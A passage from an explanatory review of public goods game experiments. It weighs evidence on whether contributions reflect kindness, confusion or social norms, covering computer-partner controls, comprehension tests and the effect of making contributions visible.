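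In the last version, the row number has nothing to do with anyone's contribution or earnings, so no preference about the other players could make a person respond to it. The tables still rose about two-thirds as steeply as in the standard version. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute this remaining slope to confusion and to anchoring, which is letting an irrelevant number influence a decision. Others have found that people write rising tables even when their partners are computers.

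Participants who saw this table first among the four responded to the meaningless number even more strongly (0.473), so the response probably didn't arise because people had just filled in several similar tables and overlooked what was different about this one. Participants could still have assumed from the general instructions that the rows meant something, so Katuščák and Miklánek reran the standard and the meaningless versions with 60 new people in each. This time the instructions stated outright that the row number had no connection with what the others gave, and participants took a quiz.

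The slope in the meaningless version was 59 percent of the standard one, and 45 percent among those who answered every quiz question correctly. The 45 percent figure has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points, and people who pass a quiz may differ from others in more than their understanding. Participants may also have been trying to please the experimenters, who concluded from another team's estimates of such effects that this could explain at most 22 percent of the slope in the meaningless version.

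The exact shares are less secure than the general finding because they assume that the four causes add up without influencing each other, and because two of the labels are broad. A person who repays kindness to strangers in general would count as a conformist, and an altruist who gives more when richer would count as averse to inequality. The negligible role of reciprocity may also be specific to games like this one. When the other three each give one more token, the player gains 2.25 tokens, but each of the three also gains 1.25. Since they benefit from giving as a group, their generosity may not seem to call for repayment. In an earlier experiment by Nicholas Bardsley and Rupert Sausgruber, reciprocity had twice the weight of conformity, though Katuščák and Miklánek argue that the design understated conformity.

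Fallucchi and colleagues reached a more favourable view of the people who match others closely. They added games like Keser's, in which giving some tokens is the selfish choice. In one of them, the contribution that earned a player the most was again 7 of 20 tokens, whatever the others gave. If the others give 2 each, a player who copies them earns £14.72. Giving 7 instead would earn the player £15.47 and add £2 to the earnings of each of the others, so copying leaves everyone worse off.

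Most of the close matchers matched others' contributions when doing so made the group better off and generally stopped when it left everyone worse off. Someone matching out of habit or confusion would have matched in both cases. Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that these people follow a social norm of doing one's share and understand the payoffs well enough to know when the norm makes sense. They reject confusion, inequity aversion and warm glow as explanations for this group.

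The two experiments may be compatible, because Fallucchi and colleagues' conclusion concerns the roughly one quarter of people who closely match others' contributions, while Katuščák and Miklánek averaged over everyone, including people who respond weakly or erratically. The displays also differed, since Fallucchi and colleagues printed on each token what it would earn in either account, which probably made the payoffs easier to understand than a standard instruction sheet does. The two teams still disagree about inequity aversion, and neither experiment settles the question.

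A person's type can also change with the payoffs. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* found that most people responding to another player's move changed strategy from one game to another. They were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would gain them little or cost the other player a lot. Either concern for the other player or noisy choice would produce this pattern. A second experiment estimated both for each person and found that most placed a positive weight on the other's earnings, even after allowing for error.

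The strategy method also shows subjects only the average of the others' contributions, so they can't respond to how those contributions are distributed. An average of 10 tokens could mean that all three others gave 10, or that two gave 15 and the third gave nothing. In the second case, someone who wants to do as most people do might give 15, while someone who hates being exploited might give nothing, but each must enter one contribution that covers both cases.

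## Experiments that remove the reason to help others

Katuščák and Miklánek found that people's contribution tables still rise when the numbers in the rows mean nothing. Other experimenters have applied a similar idea to ordinary contributions by changing the game so that giving no longer benefits the group, though a player still earns the most by giving nothing. Even a generous player then has little reason to give, so the experimenters count whatever people still give as confusion. They attribute the extra giving in the standard game to kindness, a label that covers altruism, warm glow, fairness and reciprocity.

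Suppose people give 50 percent of their tokens in the standard game and 30 percent in the altered one. Confusion then accounts for 30 of the 50 points, or 60 percent of all giving, and kindness for the other 20. This subtraction works only if the altered game confuses people as much as the standard one and leaves them no other reason to give, and no design meets both conditions perfectly.

### Paying people by rank

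Andreoni's *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995) was the first systematic attempt to separate kindness from confusion. He recruited 120 students from economics classes to play in groups of five, which a computer reshuffled after each of ten rounds. Each student had 60 tokens a round. A token was worth one cent if kept, or half a cent to every group member if contributed. Forty students played this standard game.

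Another 40 students faced the same choices, but the standard formula now determined only their rank within their group. The student with the highest result received 95 cents, and the others received 87, 80, 73 and 65 cents in order. Students who tied split the money for the places they shared. Whoever gives the least ranks highest, so giving nothing is still the best way to make money.

Students paid this way cannot gain by giving together, because each group receives $4.00 a round whatever its members do. Suppose three students each give all 60 of their tokens and the other two give nothing. In the standard game, each of the three earns 90 cents, compared with 60 cents if nobody gives. Under payment by rank, they share the bottom three places and receive about 73 cents each, compared with 80 cents if nobody gives.

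Students paid by rank also learn how they compare with the others, and that information could affect their behaviour by itself. Andreoni therefore had the last 40 students play the standard game for the standard payoffs, but told them their rank after every round.

| | Standard game | Standard payoffs, rank shown | Payment by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, all rounds | 44.1% | 22.8% | 12.6% |
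| Average contribution, round 1 | 56.0% | 45.8% | 32.7% |
| Students giving something, all rounds | 72.3% | 56.8% | 25.5% |
| Students giving something, round 1 | 80% | 90% | 65% |

Andreoni estimated confusion and kindness from the share of students who gave anything. When students were paid by rank, 25.5 percent gave, which he took as the minimum amount of confusion. Other students saw the same information about rank but received the standard payoffs. The share who gave was 31.3 percentage points higher in that group, and he took the difference as the minimum amount of kindness.

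These students differed from those in the standard game by another 15.5 points, which Andreoni could not classify as kindness or confusion. Seeing their rank may have helped students work out that free-riding pays, in which case the lost contributions had come from confusion. It may also have turned their attention from helping one another to finishing first, in which case the lost contributions had come from kindness.

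Andreoni expressed these gaps as shares of the students who gave in the standard game, and averaged the shares over the ten rounds. On that measure, 33 percent of giving came from confusion, 43 percent came from kindness, and 23 percent could have come from either. Kindness therefore accounts for between 43 and 67 percent of giving, which he summarised as about half.

The bounds are much looser if one counts tokens instead of people. Averaged over the ten rounds, at least 28 percent of the tokens given were given out of confusion, at least 23 percent were given out of kindness, and 48 percent could be either. Showing students their rank halved the number of tokens they gave but had a smaller effect on the number of students who gave any.

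The method also gives an impossible result in round 1, the round closest to a single decision. More students gave something when they knew they would see their rank (90 percent) than in the standard game (80 percent). As a result, confusion accounts for at least 81 percent of giving and kindness for at least 31 percent, which add up to more than 100. The difference is only four students, so it may well be chance. Counting tokens instead of givers produces a possible result, with at least 58 percent confusion, at least 23 percent kindness and 18 percent unclassified.

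Andreoni expected his design to overstate confusion, partly because paying by rank complicates the instructions. Some students may also have been kind at their own expense, which the method counts as confusion. One kept everything for the first half of the game and then gave everything, explaining that this was to "give others a chance".

Payment by rank could also hide confusion, because it changes what a mistake costs. If the other four members give nothing, a student who gives one token loses half a cent in the standard game. Under payment by rank, the same gift drops the student from a five-way tie to last place and costs 15 cents. If people make expensive mistakes less often, as Anderson and colleagues' model assumes, small mistaken gifts should be rarer under payment by rank. Large ones might be more common, since giving all 60 tokens also costs 15 cents, half of what it costs in the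 standard game. The overall direction of the bias is therefore unclear.

### Playing with computers

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), Houser and Kurzban used the simpler method of replacing the other players with computers. Their 52 participants, students at the University of Arizona, had 50 tokens a round for ten rounds and a return of 0.5. Twenty of them played in five fixed groups of four people, and the other 32 each played with three computers.

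These 32 participants knew that their partners were computers. Before every decision, they learned how much the computers would give in total and read a reminder that their own choice could not affect it. Houser and Kurzban set the total at what three average players had given in the same round of the human game, which was 93 tokens in round 1. Only the participant earned anything from the group account, so giving to it could not help anyone else in the group.

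Subjects gave 52.8 percent of their tokens when they played with people and 28.6 percent when they played with computers. Houser and Kurzban divide the second figure by the first to estimate that confusion accounts for 54 percent of giving. In round 1 the averages were 62 and 46 percent, which puts the share at 74 percent.

Houser and Kurzban thought their design, unlike Andreoni's, would understate confusion, because playing with computers may make the incentives easier to see. A player who knows the others will give exactly 93 tokens only has to compare earning one cent for each token kept with earning half a cent for each token given.

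Other features of the design push the estimate up. Participants might give because the money they leave behind stays in the experimenters' budget, or because the experimenters know who is playing with computers and might think them greedy. They might also doubt what they were told about the computers. Payment by rank removes the first motive, because the experimenters pay out the same total whatever participants do.

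The human groups are also a weak point, because they contained only 20 people, who gave unusually large amounts throughout the game. The groups also stayed together, so some of this giving may have been strategic rather than a result of kindness or confusion. The gap between the two versions therefore cannot be attributed entirely to kindness.

Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler (2005) raise another objection in *Can public goods experiments inform policy?*. People in the human groups learned what the others had given only after deciding, while those playing with computers learned it beforehand. The computers also gave the average of all the human groups, so people playing with them did not see the varied histories of contributions that people in the human groups saw. Both differences matter if people look to others' contributions for clues about what to do.

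Paul Ferraro and Christian Vossler ran a larger experiment that avoids both problems. Their 160 students at Georgia State University played for 25 rounds in groups of four with a return of 0.5. Half played with people and half with computers. Each person playing with computers had a "twin" in a human group and, after every round, saw the same contributions the twin had seen. The computers' choices for the whole game were in a sealed envelope on the person's desk, which they could open at the end to check that nobody had changed the choices.

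Contributions averaged 32.5 percent with people and 16.8 percent with computers, which again implies that confusion accounts for 52 percent of giving. In the published version, *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Ferraro and Vossler (2010) conclude that confused players take cues from the others' behaviour and from the numbers in the instructions. If so, a confused player can look like a conditional cooperator.

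### Whether people mean to give to computers

Ferraro and Vossler also tested whether people who give to computers are being generous, either to the experimenter or, out of habit, to the machine. Goeschl and Lohse (2018) describe the evidence in *Cooperation in Public Good Games. Calculated or Confused?* When Ferraro and Vossler added a table of payoffs to the instructions, the share of people who gave something to the computers fell from 60 to 15 percent. People who understood the game and wanted to give money back to the experimenter would have had no reason to stop. In group interviews afterwards, nobody named this as a main motive. Participants said instead that they could not find the best strategy, or that they had split their tokens because they were unsure.

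This is good evidence that most giving to computers is a mistake, though a payoff table might also suggest to people that the experimenter wants them to maximise their earnings. It also suggests that the mistake comes from the instructions. Andreoni's instructions included a table of what each member receives for a given group total, but the table did not show how much a player's own contribution takes out of their private account. Cotten and colleagues note that standard instructions generally leave this out.

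Goeschl and Lohse had each participant play both with people and with computers, so they could identify which participants were confused and not just estimate how many were. Nearly half gave something to the computers. A seven-second time limit did not increase that share, so haste is probably not the main cause of the confusion. The time limit did reduce contributions to other people, but only among participants who had given nothing to the computers.

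### Single decisions

Most of these experiments lasted many rounds, but two gave no feedback between decisions. In Ferraro, Rondeau and Poe (2003), 85 Cornell undergraduates made one decision each in groups of 21. Each had $12, and each dollar contributed returned 7 cents to every group member. Contributions above a group total of $100 earned nothing, so the best outcome for the group was an average contribution of only $4.76. According to Cotten and colleagues, people gave an average of $2.14 when grouped with other people and $1.16 when grouped with computers, so confusion accounts for 54 percent of giving.

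The women in this experiment gave 92 cents more than the men when they played with people and $1.24 more when they played with computers. After subtracting what each group gave when playing with computers, as a measure of confusion, the men were slightly more generous than the women, by 93 cents to 61.

Cotten and colleagues then repeated Goeree and colleagues' experiment, which used a sheet of ten decisions. Twenty-three students at the University of Tennessee played with people and 30 played with computers. Those playing with people gave an average of 35 percent of their tokens, and those playing with computers gave 27 percent, which suggests that about 75 percent of giving came from confusion.

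Those who played with computers also responded to the payoffs much as those who played with people did. When the return doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 in groups of four, average contributions rose from 5.2 to 9.9 tokens out of 25 with people, and from 2.7 to 7.7 with computers. Cotten and colleagues also fitted the altruism model to both sets of data. It implied that a typical person would give up 5 cents for another person to gain a dollar, and 4 cents for a computer to do so, although the computers earned nothing.

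People give more when others gain more, which Goeree and colleagues took as evidence of altruism. Cotten and colleagues' result suggests that at least part of this response comes from people who see a number change and assume their choice should change too. The experiment is too small to show that people respond equally to humans and computers, but it casts doubt on estimates of altruism based on varying the payoffs.

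### The black box

Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West, both zoologists at Oxford, published an experiment in 2013 in which participants did not even know that there were other players. *Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure. The 236 participants played in groups of four and each had 40 coins a round. A computer reshuffled the groups every round.

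In one version, participants did not know they were in a group. The instructions said only that they could keep their coins or put some into a "black box", which would apply a mathematical function with a random component and return zero or more coins. The box actually connected them to three other people and paid out as a standard public goods game would. Participants saw only what they had put in and got back. Each game lasted 20 rounds, with a return of 0.4 or 1.6.

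Every participant also played the ordinary game with full instructions. Some learned after each round what the others in their group had given, and the rest also learned what the others had earned.

Burton-Chellew and West (2022) review the results in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*. When the return on contributions made free-riding profitable, average contributions began at around 40 to 50 percent and fell to about 15 percent in both the black box and the ordinary game. They argue that researchers therefore cannot rule out that people in the ordinary game are selfish but ignorant, and learn by trial and error. People who saw the others' earnings gave less than those who saw only contributions, which seems odd if people give to raise others' earnings.

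However, the match at the start of the game is weak evidence about a single decision. Someone who knows nothing about the box and picks a number between 0 and 40 at random puts in 20 coins on average, half the maximum, and Nax and colleagues describe the early choices as nearly random. Another process, such as a norm of giving half, could produce a similar average.

A selfish person also has good reason to put coins into a box they do not understand if they have 19 more rounds to use what they learn, whereas someone who decides only once has no use for that information.

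People gave less when they saw others' earnings, perhaps because they learned from free-riders' earnings how the game works, or perhaps because they became competitive. Andreoni's result for students who saw their rank is ambiguous in the same way.

The games with a return of 1.6 give clearer evidence of error, because both selfish and generous players should contribute everything. Some people learned to do this and others did not, even with full instructions. The only obvious sensible reason to hold back is to avoid falling behind, since a person who keeps a coin while others give theirs ends up ahead of them.

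Other researchers disputed Burton-Chellew and West's conclusions. Camerer (2013), in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality*, replied that evidence from many variants of these games, different cultures and brain studies shows that people are generous deliberately, not by mistake. The economist Herbert Gintis told Live Science that the experiment did not rule out that people follow a social norm of generosity. He added that people usually give more when they know the money will do some good, such as helping flood victims.

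Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2013), in *Confusion and learning in the voluntary contributions game*, also compared the ordinary game with a version that gave people little information, but came to a different conclusion. They found that confusion does not necessarily make people look more cooperative than they are, and that simple learning cannot produce the pattern of contributions researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

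The two teams seem to disagree mainly about how contributions change over time, which has little bearing on a one-time decision. The experiments with computers and with payment by rank are more useful for understanding such a decision, because their participants did know the rules.

### From first rounds to a single decision

The table shows average contributions in the first round or, where there was no feedback, in all decisions.

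| Experiment | Standard game | No reason to help | Share counted as confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni, round 1 | 56% | 33% | 58% |
| Houser and Kurzban, round 1 | 62% | 46% | 74% |
| Ferraro, Rondeau and Poe, one decision | 18% | 10% | 54% |
| Cotten and colleagues, ten decisions without feedback | 35% | 27% | 75% |

Andreoni's 58 percent is a minimum, because it leaves out the contributions he could not classify. In all four experiments, people with no reason to help still gave more than half as much as people in the standard game. If the same proportions hold for someone who gives 45 percent of their tokens in a one-shot game, confusion accounts for about 24 to 34 of those 45 percentage points and kindness for the other 11 to 21.

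Confusion may account for less than this in a game that people know they will play only once. In round 1 of a longer game, some people may put tokens into the group account just to see what happens, whether or not their partners are computers. Ferraro, Rondeau and Poe's participants played only once, so they had no such reason to contribute, and their experiment gave the lowest share of the four. But their game was unusual, with a large group, a very low return and a cap on the group account.

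Subtracting the share of people who give to computers from the share who give to people can also understate how many are kind, because the same person can be both kind and confused. Suppose half of all people are confused and would give to anyone, including a computer. Suppose half are also kind, and kindness is equally common among the confused and the unconfused. Then 50 percent give to computers and 75 percent give to people. The difference is only 25 points, although 50 percent of people are kind. If the confused half came to understand the game, half of them would still give to other people.

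Cotten and colleagues report a small pilot that is consistent with this. One of them gave 25 students in an environmental economics course new instructions, which explained that the experimenter was asking for voluntary contributions to a public good, that the good was money for the whole group, and that it was perfectly reasonable to give nothing. All but three of the students could then work out which choice would earn them the most, yet contributions started at about 50 percent. If confusion caused half of all giving and removing it had no other effect, contributions should have started at about half their usual level.

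The pilot had no comparison group, and the words "voluntary contributions" may have encouraged people to give. The results still suggest that the amount people give to computers is a poor predictor of how much contributions would fall if everyone understood the game.

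## Tests of whether players understand the game

In the experiments with computer partners, researchers infer confusion from how much people give. Since 2016, several teams have also asked players directly which choice earns the most. Their estimates of the share of people who misunderstand the linear public goods game range from under 3 percent to about 75 percent. The teams disagree about which question to ask, and about what it means when people who seem to understand the game still give money to a computer.

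### Contribution tables with computer partners

The main evidence that many people are conditional cooperators is that, in the strategy method, their contribution tables rise with the contributions of others. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) used the method with 72 people whose partners were computers. No one else could gain from a player's contribution, so even a fair-minded player who understood the payoffs had no reason to enter anything but zeros in the table.

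Katuščák and Miklánek reported that about half of the participants still counted as conditional cooperators, close to the share in ordinary groups. Ferraro and Vossler had earlier found a similar result with 40 people.

Participants who contributed more when playing with people also contributed more when playing with computers. Burton-Chellew and colleagues then asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a single round should "depend on what the other people in their group contribute". The correct answer is no. Participants who got this wrong tended to contribute more, and conditional cooperators got it wrong more often than free-riders. All of them had faced the usual control questions, but these typically ask for each player's earnings in a made-up example, and a person can do that arithmetic without noticing which contribution earns the most.

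This supports the idea that some rising tables come from people who want only to make money and misjudge which contribution earns the most. In the University of Oxford's *Giving money*, Burton-Chellew explained that many conditional cooperators seem to think generosity will earn them money. Some researchers have proposed fitting local policy to the mix of types, with appeals to other people's cooperation where most people are fair-minded and penalties where many free-ride. That advice would be unsound if the types mostly reflected how well people had understood the instructions.

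With only 72 participants, the study could not precisely estimate the share of each type. The participants also filled in the table only for computer partners, so Burton-Chellew and colleagues had to compare them with the participants of earlier studies. Burton-Chellew and two co-authors removed both limits in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022). They had 845 people in Lausanne fill in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers that chose at random, and paid them for both. Before the computer version, each participant had to click a button to confirm that the rest of the group was a computer.

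| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free-riders (zero in every row) | 10% | 17% |
| Average contribution over all rows | 34% | 30% |

Each person filled in one table for playing with people and another for playing with computers. A fair-minded player who understands the game would contribute more when other people contributed more, and would contribute nothing when playing with computers. Only 7 percent did this. Another 9 percent wrote only zeros in both tables, and 65 percent were conditional cooperators with both people and computers.

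The 7 percent figure is a strict measure, since anyone who entered even one token in one row of the computer table did not qualify. The small gap in average contributions is harder to explain away. Some participants may have wanted to be consistent across two similar tables, but the researchers expected the side-by-side comparison to make the difference between people and computers more obvious. Most participants gave conditionally to the computers regardless of which table came first.

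The layout of the table may encourage people to vary their answers. The researchers prefilled every row with zero for 64 participants. Leaving the table unchanged in the game with computers would have earned these people the most and saved them effort, but 70 percent changed it. Another 64 participants saw every row prefilled with 20 tokens, and only one of them changed every entry to zero.

### Asking about both sides of the dilemma

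Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström (2017), in *Framing and Misperception in Public Good Experiments*, tested understanding in a much larger group of 2,042 people, who first had to pass a quiz. According to Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, about 40 percent then answered wrongly when asked which choice earns a player the most, and their mix of player types was noticeably different from that of people who answered correctly.

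Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, describe the test as six questions with payment for correct answers. Some asked which choice earns the player the most, and others asked which is best for the group. Participants made mistakes on both kinds.

The two kinds of mistake should affect giving in opposite ways. Players who think that contributing is the most profitable choice will give out of self-interest, while players who do not realise that contributions make the group richer may keep everything despite wanting to help. A test that covers only the player's own earnings will miss the second mistake, and an experimenter will probably take players who make it to be selfish.

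Fosgaard and colleagues also compared the usual game, in which people give to the group account, with a version in which they take from it. The payoffs are the same in both versions, but the share of people who misunderstood them differed. The wording changed how cooperative people appeared in their contribution tables, but this effect was no longer significant once Fosgaard and colleagues left out those who had misunderstood. A smaller sample makes any effect harder to detect, though this is less of a worry with 2,042 participants than in most of these studies. The result suggests that wording may alter contributions partly by changing how people understand the game.

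### Telling people the answer

If confusion causes much of the giving, people should give less when somebody tells them which choice earns them the most. An experiment at a Munich laboratory tested this with 93 undergraduates, who played in groups of three with 20 points each and a return of 0.5. Everyone read standard instructions, and 45 also read a paragraph explaining the incentives. It said that giving nothing earns a player the most whatever the others do, that the group earns the most when everyone gives everything, and that a player who gives more than the others ends up with less than they do.

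All 93 players answered 16 control questions and saw the correct answers before making any decisions. Half of the players could earn a bonus for a correct answer, but the bonus had no significant effect on anything they did afterwards.

| | Standard instructions | Told the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Control questions answered correctly | 75% | 81% |
| Average unconditional contribution, out of 20 | 9.2 | 8.0 |
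| Conditional cooperators | 60% | 67% |
| Free-riders | 13% | 18% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that confusion about the best choice is unlikely to explain why people cooperate. They also calculated that, with so few participants, the experiment could reliably detect only differences in contributions of about 3.8 points or more, roughly two-fifths of what people gave under standard instructions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the paragraph's effect runs from a fall of about 3.9 points to a rise of about 1.5.

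The result still gives some information about the size of the effect. In the experiments with computer partners, the estimated share of giving that comes from confusion is a half or more. If that estimate were right and the paragraph had removed the confusion, contributions should have fallen by at least 4.6 points, which is outside the interval. But the paragraph may not have removed it, since it did not significantly improve people's answers to the control questions. Some may have skimmed it, and others may already have known what it said.

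People who read the paragraph explaining why giving nothing earns the most still gave 40 percent of their points on average. This matters more than the comparison between the two groups. In Cotten and colleagues' pilot, contributions started at about 50 percent after unusually clear instructions. Both results are hard to reconcile with the view that people give mainly because nobody has made the payoffs clear to them.

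### From 3 percent to 74 percent

In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) modified the 2016 study to try to remove confusion through training. In two experiments, participants received feedback on ten control questions and had to answer them all correctly before continuing. A new question then tested their understanding. It said that the rest of the group had contributed 30 units in a one-shot game, and asked a player who wanted to maximise their own benefit "how much should you contribute to the project". The correct answer is zero, and only 2.5 percent of participants misunderstood in the first experiment and 4 percent in the second.

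These well-trained participants gave significantly more when they played with people than with computers, and the mix of types also differed. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences, not confusion, are crucial when people play with people. They suggested that those who gave to computers were mostly following a social norm.

Two groups of researchers replied in letters to the journal. Strømland and colleagues pointed out that Wang and colleagues had also asked the question from the 2016 study in their second experiment, and 74 percent of participants got it wrong even though they had passed the quiz. Wang and colleagues had called that question "not directly relevant to the misunderstanding of the game". Strømland and colleagues replied that someone who understands the game should be able to answer both that question and the quiz.

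Wang and colleagues had also found no significant link between answers to the 2016 question and people's types. Strømland and colleagues objected that a sample of 72 is too small to detect one. About 53 of the 72 answered wrongly and 19 correctly. With groups that size, a study can reliably detect only a gap of at least 35 to 40 percentage points in the share of conditional cooperators, and the real gap could easily be smaller.

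Wang and colleagues attributed the low level of confusion to their training. In a letter, Fosgaard and Wengström objected that the study had no comparison group with the usual, lighter training, so nobody can tell what the training achieved. They also noted that Wang's participants gave substantial amounts to computers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were no longer confused.

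Wang and colleagues answered both letters. In *Reply to Strømland et al.* (2024) they argued that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation, and in *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* (2024) they again rejected confusion as an explanation. Minimising confusion is good advice for new experiments, but it does not help much with older ones, because their participants contributed 40 to 50 percent of their endowments with only the understanding that the usual instructions gave them.

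### What the two questions measure

Wang and colleagues' question gives the others' total contribution and asks for the best reply to it. A person can answer by working out that single case. If the return is 0.4, for instance, the others' 30 units pay the player 12 whatever the player does, and the player loses 0.6 on each unit contributed. Someone can work this out without seeing that the best reply would also be zero if the others had given 5 units or 55.

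The 2016 question is about the general rule, so it can identify people who think the game has a threshold or some other feature that makes the best contribution depend on what others do. Strømland and colleagues point out another mistake that only the 2016 question can detect, the belief that a player's choice can influence the others within the same round. Suppose a player with a return of 0.4 thinks the group members decide one after another, and that each token she gives will lead the other three to give two more between them. She expects each token to bring her 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 tokens, so giving looks profitable. Wang's question fixes the others' total at 30, so she cannot influence it. She correctly answers zero, but then contributes in the game because she expects to profit, not out of kindness.

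Someone who knows that zero is best might still answer yes to the 2016 question after reading it quickly, because a player's earnings do depend on what the others give. A confused player could also pass, since anyone who believes that giving everything always earns the most would correctly answer that the best choice does not depend on the others. So the 74 percent probably includes some people who understood the game, and the other 26 percent may include some who did not.

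Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, provide the best evidence on what this type of question measures. They asked 616 people in Lausanne a nearly identical question and made clear that it concerned a one-round game. Only 25 percent answered correctly. Another 53 percent said that the best contribution depends on what the others give, 19 percent that it sometimes does, and 3 percent that they did not know. Wang's participants did no better despite their training, though this comparison is loose because the two studies took place in different laboratories.

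A fourth way to measure understanding is to ask participants whether they understood. In Struwe and colleagues' experiments on the size of the return, only 2.8 percent of participants reported that they had not fully understood the task. This figure is of limited use because people who confidently misread the payoffs would not report a misunderstanding.

| How researchers measured understanding | Who did so | Share who misunderstood |
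|---|---|---|
| Participants judged their own understanding | Struwe and colleagues | 2.8% |
| Best contribution when the others give 30 | Wang and colleagues | 2.5–4% |
| Best contribution for the player, after a quiz | Fosgaard and colleagues | about 40% |
| Whether the best contribution depends on the others | Burton-Chellew and Guérin | 75% |
| Whether the best contribution depends on the others, after stricter training | Wang and colleagues | 74% |

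The 75 percent in the table includes the few people who answered that they did not know.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin also had everyone play one round with computers before the main game and another afterwards. In the first, 86 percent of those who failed the question gave something to the computers, compared with 69 percent of those who answered correctly. In the second, the figures were 77 and 49 percent. The question therefore predicts behaviour, but about half of those who answered it correctly had given money to computers minutes earlier. Either many of them answered correctly without understanding the game, or much of the giving to computers has a cause other than misunderstanding.

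### Confusion or a norm

Wang and colleagues suggest that people give to computers out of a social norm. Someone who is used to doing their share may do it without asking who benefits. Explaining the payoffs should stop confused people from giving to computers, but it should have less effect on people who are following a norm.

Some evidence suggests that people contribute because they are confused about the game. In Ferraro and Vossler's experiments, far fewer people with computer partners contributed once the instructions included a payoff table. Fosgaard and Wengström point out that, in the same work, people with computer partners gave less when the instructions called contributions "donations" than when they called them "investments". A norm of generosity should, if anything, have made people give more when they read "donations". The result makes sense if the word "investment" leads some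 people to expect a profit.

People's own accounts of their motives also fit confusion better. Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked 568 of their participants what best described their motivation when they played with people. Making as much money as possible for themselves was the choice of 54 percent, while 6 percent chose making more than the others, 28 percent chose avoiding unequal outcomes, and 12 percent chose making money for the group even at their own expense. But they had just played nine rounds in a fixed group, where a selfish person can have strategic reasons to give. Contributions had also fallen by then, so some may have been describing how they felt at the end.

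Other evidence suggests that playing with a computer is not equivalent to having nobody to help. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment in *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, people cooperated about as much with a computer as with a person, but defected 16 percent more often against a roulette wheel. The experimenters had not told them how the computer made its choices, so some may have thought it could react to theirs. This is less of a problem for the Lausanne experiments, where participants knew that the computers chose at random. Even so, replacing the computers with dice would be a cleaner test.

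*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* replies that, even if the norm explanation is right, a habit of cooperating strong enough to make people give to a machine could also make them give when they play once with anonymous strangers. Their gifts would then be weak evidence of how much they value the strangers' earnings. That is a serious problem for anyone who uses the game to measure altruism or a dislike of inequality. It is less of a problem for the broader claim that people knowingly give up money, because a person who follows a norm can understand exactly what it costs. The students in Munich who read that giving nothing would earn them the most, and gave 40 percent anyway, may have been knowingly following such a norm.

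## Embarrassment, shame and approval when contributions are visible

People may follow a norm of doing their share partly because others would think badly of them if they didn't. This motive should not matter in the standard public goods game, because players never learn who gave what. Experimenters who want to study it therefore have to show players' faces, names or individual contributions to the rest of the group.

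### Shame, pride and guilt

Shame is the discomfort of having others know that one gave little, and pride is the pleasure of having them know that one gave a lot. Guilt is the discomfort of having let others down, and people can feel it even if nobody finds out. The public goods experiments do not distinguish embarrassment from shame.

Samak and Sheremeta (2013), in *Visibility of Contributors and Cost of Information*, add a term for social image to a player's payoff, and it counts only when others can see the contribution. A simple version of the shame part is a cost for each token by which a contribution falls short of what observers think decent:

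satisfaction = own earnings − *V* × *k* × (decent contribution − *g*)

*V* is 1 if others can see the contribution and 0 if they can't, and *k* is the shame a player feels for each token they fall short of the decent amount. Each token up to that amount costs the player 1 − *a* and avoids *k* in shame, so a visible player gives the decent amount if *k* is above 1 − *a*. Suppose the return *a* is 0.4 and observers expect 10 of 20 tokens. A visible free-rider gains 6 tokens by keeping those 10. If *k* is 0.8, the shame is equivalent to losing 8 tokens, so the player does better to give the 10. If nobody can see the choice, there is no shame and the player gives nothing.

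Pride would add a reward for each visible token above the decent amount. Guilt works like shame but does not depend on *V*, so hiding the choice does not remove it.

The contribution people consider decent may depend on what the others give. If it is the others' average, people who feel enough shame at giving less will match it, and any common contribution can be an equilibrium, as with inequity aversion. This includes zero, because free-riding brings no shame when everyone else free-rides.

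### A single decision on a blackboard

Rege and Telle (2001), in *An Experimental Investigation of Social Norms*, ran the experiment closest to a one-shot game. They put 80 students at the University of Oslo in groups of ten, nearly all of them strangers to one another. Each student took 150 kroner (about $17) from a box and went behind a screen, where not even the experimenters could see, to divide the money between an envelope to keep and an envelope to put back. The experimenters doubled whatever the group put back and split it equally among the ten members. Each krone put back therefore returned 0.2 kroner to every member, and a student who put back everything ended up with 120 kroner less than by keeping it all.

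In half of the sessions the experimenters shuffled the returned envelopes before opening them, so nobody could tell who had given what. In the other half each student opened their own envelope in front of the group, counted the money and wrote the amount on a blackboard. Students knew from the start which procedure applied and sealed their envelopes before the first amount went up, so they could react to the prospect of exposure but not to what others had given.

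In Rege and Telle's experiment, average contributions were 34.4 percent of the endowment when hidden and 68.2 percent when public. When they worded the instructions in terms of a "community", cooperating and free-riding, contributions were 55.1 percent when hidden and 77.3 percent when public. Each version had only 20 students, so the effect sizes are imprecise, but a gap this large between hidden and public giving is very unlikely to be due to chance.

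The number of students who gave nothing was about the same in all four versions. Exposure mainly led people who would have given part of their money to give all of it. That is a little odd if shame is at work, since those who give nothing have the most to be ashamed of. Perhaps some people don't care what strangers think of them.

Two years earlier, Gächter and Fehr (1999), in *Collective action as a social exchange*, had found instead that the prospect of social approval was too weak by itself to reduce free-riding. It raised contributions only when group members were at least a little familiar with each other. Gächter and Fehr also found signs of multiple equilibria, as one would expect if people judge a contribution against what others give.

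Rege and Telle suggest that the strangers in their experiment responded because they handled real banknotes and coins, whereas an abstract game may not remind people of the norms they follow in daily life. The experiment had no abstract version for comparison, so this is a guess.

### Faces and amounts

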